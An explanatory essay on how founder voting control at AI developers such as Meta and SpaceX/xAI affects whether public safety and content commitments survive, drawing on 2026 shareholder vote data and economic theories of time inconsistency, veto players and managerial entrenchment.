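# Founder control and abrupt policy reversals at AI developers

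## What is founder control, and what counts as a unilateral reversal?

Founder control is the usual term for a chief executive holding enough votes to decide every shareholder vote at his company. Two large AI developers have such a chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg, who started Facebook in 2004, has about 61% of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Elon Musk has more than 80% at SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026. The purchase included the social network X, formerly Twitter. The word "founder" is a little loose, since Musk bought Twitter and did not start it. "Controlling leader" is more exact, because the position depends on votes.

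A commitment is a public statement by an AI developer about what it will or will not do, whether or not any law enforces it. For example, a developer may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, or to keep certain kinds of posts off a platform. The worry about founder control is that a leader with enough votes to prevent his own dismissal can drop a commitment overnight, and nobody can stop him. This worry may be misplaced, because those votes also protect him from pressure to break his word, and developers whose chief executives lack such votes, including Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, may keep their commitments no better. Comparing the two groups' records requires establishing what the votes allow a leader to do and which policy changes to count.

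### Shares, votes and boards

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It entitles the holder to part of any dividend, part of whatever remains if the company closes, and usually one vote at the shareholders' meeting. Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who, with the people under him, makes almost all the decisions that users of the company's products notice.

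Dual-class shares loosen the link between owning and voting. The company issues two kinds of share, with the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes. At Meta and SpaceX a Class A share, the kind that the public buys, has one vote. A Class B share, which the controlling leader and a few insiders hold, has ten. Suppose a holder has *a* ordinary shares and *b* ten-vote shares, and the company has *A* and *B* of them outstanding in all. His share of the votes is then

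(a + 10b) / (A + 10B)

while his share of the equity, meaning the ownership, is only (a + b) / (A + B).

A founder's share of the votes can be much larger than his share of the company. For example, if a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 shares with ten votes each, a founder who holds all the ten-vote shares and no others owns 10% of the company but casts 100 of its 190 votes, or 53%. If his ten-vote shares make up a fraction *x* of all shares, he has 10*x* votes for every 1 − *x* that the others have, so he keeps his majority as long as *x* is above one eleventh, about 9.1%.

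Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" if one holder or group has over half the votes for directors. A controlled company may skip some of the exchange's rules on board independence, including the requirement that most directors be independent of the company.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta held its 2026 annual meeting on 27 May. According to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed two days later, holders of 1,758,006,749 Class A shares and 342,307,492 Class B shares attended or sent in their votes. With one vote per Class A share and ten per Class B share, that makes 5.18 billion votes. Meta reported turnout of 92.19% of all votes, so the denominator, A + 10B, must be about 5.62 billion.

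The numerator is Zuckerberg's total of 3,418,879,127 votes. *Meta AGM Results*, from the governance newsletter corpgov, takes this figure from Meta's proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before a meeting. Dividing it by the total number of votes gives him a 60.8% share. He had 66% at the meeting, where some other shareholders did not turn up.

His equity stake is much smaller, at about 13%. The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3.42 billion votes, almost exactly his own total, so nearly all of his votes must come from Class B. At ten votes each, he must hold roughly 342 million of those shares. Subtracting the nine extra votes on each Class B share from the total of 5.62 billion votes gives about 2.54 billion shares in the company.

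At the same meeting shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. It received 1,312,681,056 votes in favour and 3,647,675,248 against, which is 26.5% support if one leaves out abstentions. Meta does not publish how Zuckerberg voted, but there is little mystery about it, because only the "against" column is large enough to hold his 3.42 billion votes. Without them, 228,796,121 votes against remain, and support among everyone else comes to 85.2%. corpgov did the same subtraction for every item on the ballot:

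| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Child safety as a factor in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |

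Zuckerberg's votes decided the outcome in the top three rows but not in the bottom three. The proposals closest to AI and to safety would have failed by a wide margin without him, and the other shareholders gave him 79.4% support as a director. This is limited evidence of their views on safety, since a shareholder can want a careful company and still see no use in another report. But on this evidence, he was not blocking a majority of investors who wanted stricter safety policies. The other shareholders objected instead to the voting structure.

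Meta's board opposed the change to one vote per share, arguing in the company's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) that the current structure lets directors and management focus on the long term and that the board provides robust independent oversight. A shareholder proposal is normally a request to the board, so even a clear majority would not by itself have abolished the ten-vote shares.

Meta counts eleven of its twelve directors as independent. Under the stock exchange's definition, this means they don't work for the company or have close business ties to it, but they can still owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes. John Elkann joined the board in 2024, and his attendance in 2025 fell below 75%, a level most other directors reached. He won re-election with 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming Zuckerberg supported the whole slate.

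### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Musk's control was harder to see from outside until recently. He bought Twitter in October 2022, took it private and later renamed it X. He founded xAI as a private company in 2023. Neither company had to disclose publicly who held its votes. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and xAI has since been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 3 June for its stock-market listing, treats both deals as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

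Under the prospectus, SpaceX has ten-vote shares like Meta's, and its Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. Before the offering, Musk had 85.1% of the votes. As long as any Class B share exists, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. All shareholders together elect the rest. Musk has a majority in both votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to this combination in a letter to SpaceX, describing the weighted votes and the separate class vote as two departures from its principles that reinforce each other (CII, 2026).

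The clause on dismissal is more unusual. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds more than nine tenths of Class B. Before the listing, pension funds protested that "as a mathematical matter" he could lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). At most dual-class companies, the board keeps the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, even if he could then use his votes against the directors. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that SpaceX appears to have removed even that authority.

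SpaceX is also a controlled company and told investors that it intends to use the exemptions. It still counts some of its directors as independent. Arroyo (2026) names six of them in *SpaceX director Donald Harrison resigns from board a day after US election*. Harrison, a Google executive and one of the six, left on 4 November 2026. SpaceX said that he had no disagreement with the company.

How many votes does Musk have now? The sale closed on 15 June, and the banks took up their option on 83,333,333 extra shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). With the share counts from the prospectus, the formula becomes

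(849,494,440 + 10 × 5,219,053,075) / (7,463,530,243 + 10 × 5,695,668,265) = 82.3%

which is also the figure on the prospectus cover for this case. Other figures are in circulation. The ownership table in the same prospectus has 84.4% after the offering, because it adds 350 million Class B shares that Musk could acquire through options and starts from somewhat different totals. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the version for European buyers, has 83.6%. No decision at a shareholders' meeting turns on the difference.

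The figures for his equity vary more, and press reports of them are unreliable. One Fortune article gives the pension funds' figure of 42% but also says that he owns over 50% of the shares and can therefore choose controlled-company status, although that status depends on votes, not shares. The counts above give him 6.07 billion of 13.16 billion shares after the offering, or 46%. But 1.3 billion of his shares are an award that he has yet to earn. The conditions include a Mars colony of a million people, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. He can already vote these shares. Excluding them from both his holdings and the total lowers his equity to 40% and his votes to about 78%, so his control does not depend on them.

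Selling shares would not quickly end Musk's control either. A Class B share becomes an ordinary share when its owner sells it to an outsider, and the company may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities that its charter permits. The other current Class B holders have about 477 million of these shares. If they kept them, Musk could in principle reduce his holding to 480 million Class B shares and no other shares. He would then have under 4% of the company and about 22% of all votes, but would still elect most of the directors and decide on his own dismissal. He may never sell that much, and he has agreed with the banks not to sell any shares for 366 days after the listing.

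Musk has about 20% of the votes at Tesla, the carmaker he also runs. In early 2024 he wrote on X that he wanted about 25%, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in Westfield's *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). By contrast, nobody can overturn him at SpaceX. In October 2026 he said that both companies had set up special committees to examine a merger. Analysts at the bank Barclays estimate that if SpaceX bought Tesla, he would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. The companies have not agreed on terms.

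### From votes to product policy

Management, not shareholders, decides which images Grok will make and which insults Facebook will take down. At both companies the controlling leader also heads management and could give the order even if he owned no shares, so it is not obvious what his votes add.

Founder control matters when someone refuses an order. Suppose a chief executive orders a change and the head of safety declines to carry it out. Any chief executive can replace her. If the directors take her side, though, at an ordinary company they can tell the chief executive to back down and dismiss him if he will not. He and the people who receive the order know this before he gives it. A controlling leader can instead replace the directors, at the next election if not before, and SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk at all. SpaceX tells investors in its European prospectus that Musk will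 have the power "to control our business and affairs".

A founder's voting control therefore works mostly without a vote being held. Meta's shareholders have never had a vote on hate speech rules that Zuckerberg could win or lose. His 61% of the votes matters because an executive or director who wants to resist him has nobody higher up to appeal to. People inside the company can still argue with him, persuade him, leak or resign, but they have no veto. A veto holder is a person or body that must consent before a policy can change, and inside a controlled company every veto holder keeps that role only as long as the leader allows. Courts, regulators and business partners are different because he does not appoint them.

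These policies appear in several kinds of document, and some are far easier to change than others. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it does when they appear. Frameworks are long, and outsiders can compare successive versions. A content policy is a set of rules on what users may post or what a model may produce. Its text is also public, but much of its enforcement depends on software and instructions to moderators, which the public does not see.

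A system prompt is easier to change than either. It is a set of standing instructions, written by the developer in ordinary language, that a chatbot receives at the start of each conversation, before the user's message. The instructions might tell it to answer briefly, not to give medical doses, or to treat certain sources with caution. A leader needs fewer people to change a policy here than anywhere else it can be set, because one person with the right access can add a sentence and alter the answers that millions of people receive, without retraining the model. Unless the company publishes the prompt, users can only guess at the edit from the answers.

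SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Grok to investors as a truth-seeking model "built on our founder Elon Musk's mission". Because Musk's mission is part of Grok's official description, it is hard to treat his views on what Grok should say as outside interference.

### Four tests for a reversal

Companies revise their rules all the time, and most revisions have nothing to do with who controls the votes. The cases that matter here are narrower. A reversal is a change that withdraws or contradicts an earlier commitment or policy. It is unilateral if one person decided it and needed no one else's consent. It is undeliberated if the company made it without the review, consultation or notice that its own procedure or past practice provides for. A reversal can be either of these without being the other, which is why it helps to put separate questions to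 each case:

1. Was there an earlier commitment?
2. Who decided?
3. What review or notice did the company skip?
4. How long did the change take?

The question about commitments excludes mere changes of mood. A commitment must be specific enough for a later act to contradict it, such as a rule that names a forbidden output or a pledge to consult some body before changing the rule. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. If a company had a settled policy but never promised to keep it, a change still counts as a reversal, but a weaker one, because nobody had been told that they could rely on the old policy.

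Who made the decision is usually the hardest thing to find out. The best evidence is the leader's own statement or an internal document. Testimony from staff comes next, though people who left in anger may remember selectively. Voting control doesn't prove that a leader made a decision, only that they could have. If Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes counted as proof that he personally made a decision, every decision at Meta would be unilateral by definition, and the method alone would produce a link between founder control and unilateral reversals.

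The question about skipped review measures a company against its own procedures, so a developer that never set up a review board will look better than one that built an elaborate process and bypassed it once, even though the second may well be more careful. Considering past practice as well as written rules partly corrects for this. If a company has consulted outside experts on every major rule change for five years and then consults nobody, it has skipped review, even if no document required the consultation.

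Time is the easiest thing to measure, but also the easiest to misread, because outsiders often know only when a change was announced. It should be measured from when someone first proposes the change to when the change takes effect. A policy that seems sudden may have been in preparation for two months, in which case the developer gave too little notice but did not make a snap decision. No fixed number of days separates an abrupt change from an orderly one, since a week is fast for changing a safety framework but slow for fixing a faulty line in a system prompt.

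Larkspur is a hypothetical chatbot developer whose chief executive holds 70% of the votes. In January it announces that its chatbot will not write in the voice of any living politician, that a council of five employees will review any change to this rule, and that the public will have 14 days' notice. In May the chief executive sees a rival's parodies spreading online. She messages the engineer on duty, who deletes the rule from the system prompt within four hours. The council learns of the change from users the next day, and the old rule stays on the company's website for another nine days.

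Larkspur's change is a clear case of a unilateral and undeliberated reversal on all four questions. The company had made a specific public commitment. The chief executive decided to reverse it, as her message proves. Larkspur skipped both the council's review and the 14 days' notice, and the change took four hours.

Real cases are rarely so tidy, and small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the council had met for two weeks and voted five to nothing against the change, and the chief executive had then overruled it and given the promised notice, the reversal would be just as unilateral but no longer undeliberated. If the engineer had deleted the line on his own initiative, the change would be undeliberated, but we would learn nothing about her votes, except perhaps from what she did when she found out. The tests describe how a company made a change, not whether the change was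 good. If the rule had been looser to begin with, and she had banned the parodies overnight because fraudsters were using them, she would have moved just as fast and consulted just as little, but most people would be glad of it.

The chief executive's shareholding is the most instructive detail to change. If she held 2% of the votes instead of 70%, and all else stayed the same, the engineer would still get the message on Thursday and delete the line within four hours, because he takes orders from whoever runs the company. The difference would come after the council complains to the board on Friday. The directors could then make her restore the line because they could dismiss her, whereas with 70% of the votes she decides who sits on the board, and they can only ask.

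## Why might one person's control make promises weaker, or stronger?

An AI developer's promise is usually easy to keep on the day the company makes it and much harder later, when a rival has released a better model or a large customer wants a feature the promise rules out. Whether the company keeps it then depends on who decides and who can put pressure on them. Economists and political scientists have studied both questions for half a century, mostly in the context of governments and company takeovers, and their theories conflict on whether a promise is safer with a controlling leader.

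### The case for weaker promises

The argument has four premises:

1. A promise that is worth making in January can be worth breaking in June, even for someone who has not changed his mind about anything.
2. Whoever decides in June will do what looks best in June, unless something stops him.
3. Other people can stop him if he needs their consent, and a controlling leader needs nobody's consent.
4. One person's judgement swings further than the combined judgement of several people, so his changes of course will also be larger.

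Economists call the problem in premises 1 and 2 time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to refuse to protect any houses. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees, even though nobody has lied or changed their values.

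Patents are a closer parallel to a developer's promise. The prospect of a patent encourages people to spend money on research. Once an invention exists, though, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would therefore cancel every patent as soon as the invention existed, and inventors would learn to expect that.

Kydland and Prescott also stated the problem formally, with two periods. People act in the first period (call their action x₁) and again in the second (x₂). The government sets a policy π₂ in the second period, and S measures how well everything turns out for society. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already history. The government therefore chooses the policy at which

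∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

so that no further small change in π₂ would help. The best plan as seen from the beginning has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign is the effect that expecting the later policy has on people's earlier behaviour. The part in square brackets is what that earlier behaviour is worth. The two plans agree only if one of these is zero.

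Suppose a developer has a rule that outside experts test every model before release. In January the rule helps the company recruit researchers, win hospital contracts and persuade legislators to leave it alone. By June it has done all this, so the company no longer gains this benefit from keeping the rule, but it still has to wait for the testers. If nobody had relied on the rule, the company would never have had this benefit to lose by dropping it. Time inconsistency is therefore worst for the promises that other people take most seriously.

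The best-known application is to inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected, so a government that can choose freely each year is always tempted to arrange such a surprise. People know this and expect higher inflation. As a result, inflation ends up higher, and unemployment no lower, than if the government had been unable to try. This happens even though the policymaker in the model takes the whole future into account, and it doesn't depend on bad character. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarked that complaints about a greedy despot are easy to explain, but Kydland and Prescott had found trouble even in a society of identical households.

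This problem is not specific to founders. A board of independent directors meeting in June faces the same costs and benefits as a founder, and if it does what looks best then, it will also drop the testing rule. Founder control does, however, affect how well the remedy works. Kydland and Prescott wanted policymakers to follow simple rules, so that everyone could see a deviation, and suggested making the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. One of their ideas was for Congress to legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. A controlling leader can also announce a waiting period for changes to his own rules, but unless an outside body enforces it, he can abolish the waiting period and the rule on the same day.

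So the case against founder control depends heavily on premise 3, about consent. The standard theory here comes from the study of governments. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared presidential and parliamentary systems by counting their veto holders, which he calls "veto players". He treats a policy as a point on a map, where one axis might be the defence budget and the other the social security budget. Each veto holder has a favourite point and accepts any change that brings policy closer to it.

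When one person decides, policy matches his preference and changes whenever he changes his mind. When two people must agree, they can change policy only to options that both prefer to the present one, which is a smaller set than either would accept alone. Requiring a third person's agreement can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Tsebelis calls the set the winset and uses its size to measure how easily policy can change. In one of his examples, three people must agree, and one of them changes his preferences substantially. Policy stays the same because the other two still refuse every change he would now like.

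Two further results matter for companies. First, the distance between veto holders matters as well as their number: the further apart two people stand on the same line, the smaller the area they can agree on. An appointee who shares the leader's views exactly has the same favourite point, so requiring her signature removes nothing from the winset. Second, replacing a veto holder can allow changes that persuading her cannot. In the same three-person example, policy is stuck until a newcomer with different views takes one of the seats, which opens up a region of new policies. A controlling leader at an ordinary dual-class company can make such a replacement at the next election of directors.

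A board is also a single veto holder made up of several people, a case Tsebelis treats separately. If such a body decides by majority, it may accept more changes when its members disagree than when they are united, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. A divided board might therefore protect a promise less than one would expect from its disagreements.

The analogy with governments is limited because a parliament's consent is legally required for a new law, while most of the people who review a developer's policies have only the authority that management gives them. Tsebelis also avoided calling stability good. He expected people who dislike the present policy to prefer a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it to prefer one that cannot. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a later paper in the same tradition, describes the usual view that more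 veto holders make commitments firmer and adaptation slower, and adds that researchers have largely taken this trade-off for granted. An AI developer needs some firmness and some ability to adapt. For example, it may promise not to release a model until a particular test is complete, and then learn that the test is worthless.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, analysed that trade-off in terms of errors. Every evaluator sometimes accepts a bad proposal or rejects a good one. If one evaluator accepts a proposal with probability *p*, a proposal that must pass two evaluators in sequence is accepted with probability *p*². If either evaluator can approve it alone, the probability is *p*(2 − *p*), which is higher unless *p* is 0 or 1.

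Here, the proposals are requests to withdraw a safety rule, some justified and some not. In a made-up example, each reviewer accepts 80% of the justified requests and 30% of the unjustified ones. Requiring two approvals instead of one cuts the unjustified withdrawals from 30% to 9%, but also cuts the justified ones from 80% to 64%. The extra reviewer is worth having if bad withdrawals are common or harmful enough. Sah and Stiglitz's argument gives no reason to keep adding reviewers forever. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), examines the best committee size and level of consensus when each evaluation costs something, according to its summary.

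Premise 4 concerns how far decisions swing when few people make them. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, derived a result of this kind for appointments. A boss picks his own successor and all of his subordinates. A good boss picks a good manager with probability q₁, and a bad boss does so with a lower probability q₂. In the long run the chance that any manager is good is

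q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂)

whether one boss appoints everybody or many bosses each appoint a few. Centralisation leaves the average alone, but it ties the appointments together, because a good boss now fills many posts well and a bad one fills many posts badly.

With q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.4, for example, two thirds of managers are good in the long run. If ten separate bosses each appoint one manager, the average number of good managers is 6.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If one boss appoints all ten, the average is still 6.7, but the standard deviation rises to 2.3. The chance that all ten are good rises from 2% to 7%, and the chance that all ten are bad also rises.

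This model is about hiring, so applying it to policy requires assuming that a leader's opinions about content rules vary as his skill at hiring does, which seems plausible. Defenders of founder control can point out that the average outcome in the model does not get worse. A developer with one person in charge might have the strictest safety policy in the industry or the loosest. But the public would lose the ability to predict which, and a promise is supposed to provide that ability.

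### The case for stronger promises

The danger to a promise often comes from outside the company, rather than from the person at the top as the arguments above assume. A company that spends heavily on keeping its promises is attractive to a buyer who feels no obligation to keep them, and directors who fear such a takeover may break the promises themselves before it happens.

In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), Shleifer and Summers argued that when a company is bought against the wishes of its management, much of the gain in its share price comes from breaking promises. Share prices typically jumped in the hostile takeovers of the 1980s, and many economists read the jump as proof that the new owners would run the company better.

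They meant what economists call implicit contracts, which no court will enforce because nobody can write down in advance what the contracts require. A young employee accepts low pay while she learns the job, on the understanding that she will earn more later. A supplier builds a plant that is useful to only one customer. Both would refuse if they expected the company to cheat them afterwards, so shareholders benefit from being trusted. The problem of time inconsistency arises again here, inside a company, because shareholders could later gain by sacking the now expensive employee or by demanding better terms from the supplier once the plant is built.

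The temptation to break a promise can be very large. Shleifer and Summers imagine a firm with sales of $100, a wage bill of $70, materials costing $20 and a profit of $10. At a 10% cost of capital, the firm is worth $100. If its managers, out of loyalty, pay the workers 5% more than they need to, profit falls by $3.50 and the firm's value falls by 35%. A buyer who cuts pay to the minimum recovers all of the lost value without making the business more productive.

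According to Shleifer and Summers, shareholders can make credible promises, even ones they will later want to break, by handing control to a manager who will keep them and making him hard to remove. Entrenchment, which most writers on corporate governance consider a defect, can therefore help make a company's promises credible. If shareholders could dismiss an honest manager as soon as his honesty became expensive, including through a hostile takeover, nobody would rely on him.

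Few managers are better protected than Zuckerberg or Musk. No one can buy Meta over Zuckerberg's objection. If he decided that a safety test was worth three months' delay, an investor who disagreed could do little except sell her shares. At a company whose chief executive lacked voting control, she might organise a campaign against the directors.

Shleifer and Summers's argument requires the manager to be trustworthy before he becomes irremovable, and founders do not obviously meet that condition. They suggest that shareholders can find trustworthy managers because a chief executive has often spent 20 or 30 years in the company, depends on the colleagues who helped him rise, and has a long public record. They call this process a "loyalty filter", a phrase they borrow. Zuckerberg did not go through such a filter at Facebook because he was in charge from the start. Musk bought Twitter, which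 in this theory makes him the kind of new owner whom staff have reason to fear. Investors who buy shares in a founder's company knowingly accept his control, but they may do so because they expect him to make money, not because they trust him to keep old promises.

A founder's promises may still be more credible for a reason that does not depend on his character. Shleifer and Summers also discuss the theory of reputation, in which even a selfish manager keeps his word as long as future deals are worth more to him than what he would gain by cheating now. A leader who expects to be in charge for another thirty years has more future deals at stake than one who expects to leave in three. Concern for his reputation will restrain him only if people can tell when he has broken a promise and can take their business elsewhere.

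*The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2015) made the argument about trust testable. A takeover defence is a provision that makes a company harder to buy or its board harder to replace, such as a rule that only a third of the directors stand for election each year. The bonding hypothesis is that young companies adopt such defences to reassure the firms they do business with. For example, a customer that designs its product around a small supplier's component wants assurance that a new owner will not change the supplier's strategy the following year. Takeover defences make such a change less likely.

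*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) gives another reason investors might accept a founder's control. An entrepreneur may believe in a plan whose merits he cannot prove to others, because they lack his information or disagree with him. Control lets him pursue the plan despite their doubts, and if he is right, all shareholders profit in proportion to their holdings. The paper is about business strategy, but the same reasoning could apply to a costly safety policy whose benefits are years away and which impatient investors would cut.

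A founder's control protects only the promises he believes in. A promise that is part of his vision is safer with him than with a nervous board. But if a promise that his predecessor made, or that he made reluctantly to calm a scandal, gets in the way of that vision, his votes protect the decision to drop it. When his vision changes, investors have no more power to stop the new plan than they had to stop the old one.

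Shleifer and Summers's argument and the bonding hypothesis both require that outsiders cannot easily overturn a company's policy, but they don't require that one person inside the company can. A company with dispersed votes and strong takeover defences keeps hostile buyers away, and its directors can still dismiss the chief executive. Founder control removes the directors' check as well as the outsiders' pressure, so evidence that takeover defences make promises firmer would only partly support the claim that founder control does too.

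### A worked example

One person's control can make promises weaker or stronger, and some arithmetic helps show when one effect outweighs the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has a 20% chance each year of wanting to reverse a certain promise. If he decides alone, the promise has an 80% chance of surviving one year and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five.

If three other people must consent, and each would independently agree to the reversal half the time, all three agree with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. The probability that the promise is reversed in a given year is then 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025, and the probability that it lasts five years is 0.975⁵ ≈ 88%.

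So far the veto holders win easily. But suppose that theirs is a company with dispersed votes, where outside pressure breaks the promise with probability *r* each year whatever the people inside want. An investor might replace the directors, for instance, or a buyer might take over the company. Suppose too that the controlling leader is immune to this. The promise at the dispersed company now survives each year with probability 0.975 × (1 − *r*), against 0.8 at the controlled one. The two are equal when

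r = 1 − 0.8 / 0.975 ≈ 0.18

If outside pressure is more likely than that to break the promise in a given year, the promise is safer with the controlling leader. The threshold is the same over one year or twenty because each company's odds stay the same from year to year.

| Who must agree to a reversal | Yearly chance that outside pressure breaks the promise | Chance that the promise lasts five years |
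|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 0 | 33% |
| Leader and three independent veto holders | 0 | 88% |
| Leader and three independent veto holders | 0.10 | 52% |
| Leader and three independent veto holders | 0.18 | 33% |
| Leader and three independent veto holders | 0.25 | 21% |
| Leader and three veto holders who always agree with one another | 0 | 59% |
| Leader and three loyal appointees | 0 | 33% |

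The last two rows are relevant whenever a company describes its review process. If the three reviewers always agree with each other, because they share a background or all follow the most senior of them, they protect a promise no better than a single reviewer would. If they always agree with the leader, they add no protection, and the promise is only as durable as the leader's opinion, even though the company has a formal review process. The difference between 88% and 33% illustrates Tsebelis's point about distance.

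The result also depends heavily on the leader. If a steadier leader with sole control wants to reverse the promise with probability 0.05 a year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years, and it is safer with him than at the dispersed company once outside pressure there exceeds 0.044 a year. If an erratic leader wants to reverse it with probability 0.5 a year, the chance falls to 3% and the threshold rises to 0.47. Whether founder control weakens promises may therefore depend more on the founder than on the company's charter, which would make general rules hard to write.

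Two of the model's assumptions favour the controlling leader. The first is that such a leader is immune to outside pressure. In practice, advertisers can leave, governments can impose fines and engineers can resign. To the extent that this pressure falls equally on both kinds of company, it cancels out of the comparison, and *r* should measure only the extra pressure from shareholders' votes and takeovers. The second assumption is that outside pressure only threatens the promise. Investors sometimes want a company to keep its word, and when they do, dispersed votes protect the promise in two ways. The other shareholders gave only lukewarm support to the safety proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting, which suggests that investors' help might be weak there.

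The assumption that veto holders decide independently favours them. People who have worked together for years rarely do, and the same news story that makes a leader want to drop a promise will often sway his colleagues. The true figure for a good review process presumably lies between 59% and 88%, before accounting for outside pressure.

### The evidence from listed companies

The ideal test would follow hundreds of dated public promises from companies with concentrated and dispersed control, and measure how long each promise lasted after it became expensive to keep. The main studies of powerful chief executives and dual-class companies measure other things, mostly share prices, but they can still provide some evidence about whether the mechanisms in the two theories exist.

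There is fairly direct evidence that performance swings are larger at companies with more powerful chief executives. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied 336 large American companies from the Fortune 500 between 1992 and 1999, and found that stock returns varied more where the chief executive had more power. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only manager on its board, or held the other top titles himself.

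That is what one would expect if fewer people's judgement lay behind each decision. It also fits Sah and Stiglitz's argument about appointments, since the result concerns the spread of outcomes and not the average. But variable returns don't show that a company breaks its promises. Its shares may be volatile because its leader sticks to one risky plan, which would be evidence of commitment. Founders may also choose riskier industries, although the study took account of many differences between companies. The study also measures power by titles and history, not votes, so a chief executive could score highly on all three measures and still lose his job at the next board meeting.

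*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) is the basic study of voting control. It uses a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. Because dual-class shares separate ownership from votes, researchers can study the effect of each. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes.

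Companies do not adopt dual-class shares at random, so Gompers and his co-authors used features that predict the choice, such as whether a company bears a person's name, to isolate variation that has less to do with the company's prospects. The resulting estimates were similar in size but statistically weaker. Even taken at face value, they show that investors pay less for companies where insiders have more votes, but not why. Investors might expect the insiders to break promises to them, or they might equally expect the insiders to keep expensive promises to somebody else, as Shleifer and Summers would predict.

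Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, studied how insiders use their power. They measured the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more, companies more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value, and investors put a lower value on the companies' cash. Meta would rank high on this measure because Zuckerberg's share of the votes far exceeds his share of the equity.

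These findings suggest that some controlling insiders use their freedom to benefit themselves. If dual-class companies had low share prices only because they honour costly obligations to workers and customers, we would not expect the chief executive's pay to rise with the gap as well. But the people harmed in this study are shareholders, and a leader who overpays for acquisitions may still be scrupulous, or at least consistent, about what his chatbot will say.

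A company's age seems to matter too. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste followed American companies from their stock-market listing onwards and compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies had higher valuations at first, but the advantage faded over the following years, so they compare less favourably in a sample of mature companies than in one of recent listings.

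In later work on takeover defences, Johnson, Karpoff and Yi found the same kind of reversal in company value, using a sample that included 2,283 firms that went public from 1997 to 2011. Defences went with higher value in young companies and lower value as they aged. A young firm relies heavily on a few large customers and partners, who need reassurance, while an old one has less need to offer it. Yet companies rarely remove their defences, and do so only when the defences have become very costly and removing them costs little.

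Facebook listed its shares in 2012, so Meta is well past the age at which the average dual-class company has lost its early advantage. SpaceX listed in June 2026 but has existed since 2002, and it is not obvious which date should count. Young companies benefit partly from a founder's vision that outsiders cannot yet judge. People have had more than twenty years to judge Musk's rockets, but his plans for Grok are much newer. The age effect is again an effect on company value. It would bear on promises only if the reassurance partners get from a founder's control fades along with the premium investors pay for it, and share prices cannot show whether that happens.

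Research on companies' social and environmental conduct is somewhat more relevant, because it looks at how companies treat people other than their shareholders. *Family control and corporate social responsibility* (El Ghoul, Guedhami, Wang and Kwok, 2016) compared listed companies in nine East Asian economies and found that those under family control scored lower on social responsibility. Controlling families differ from founders with dual-class shares, and several of those economies have weaker legal protection for investors than the United States. More importantly, such ratings measure a company's conduct against a common standard, regardless of what it has promised, so a company that promised nothing and did nothing could score poorly without breaking its word.

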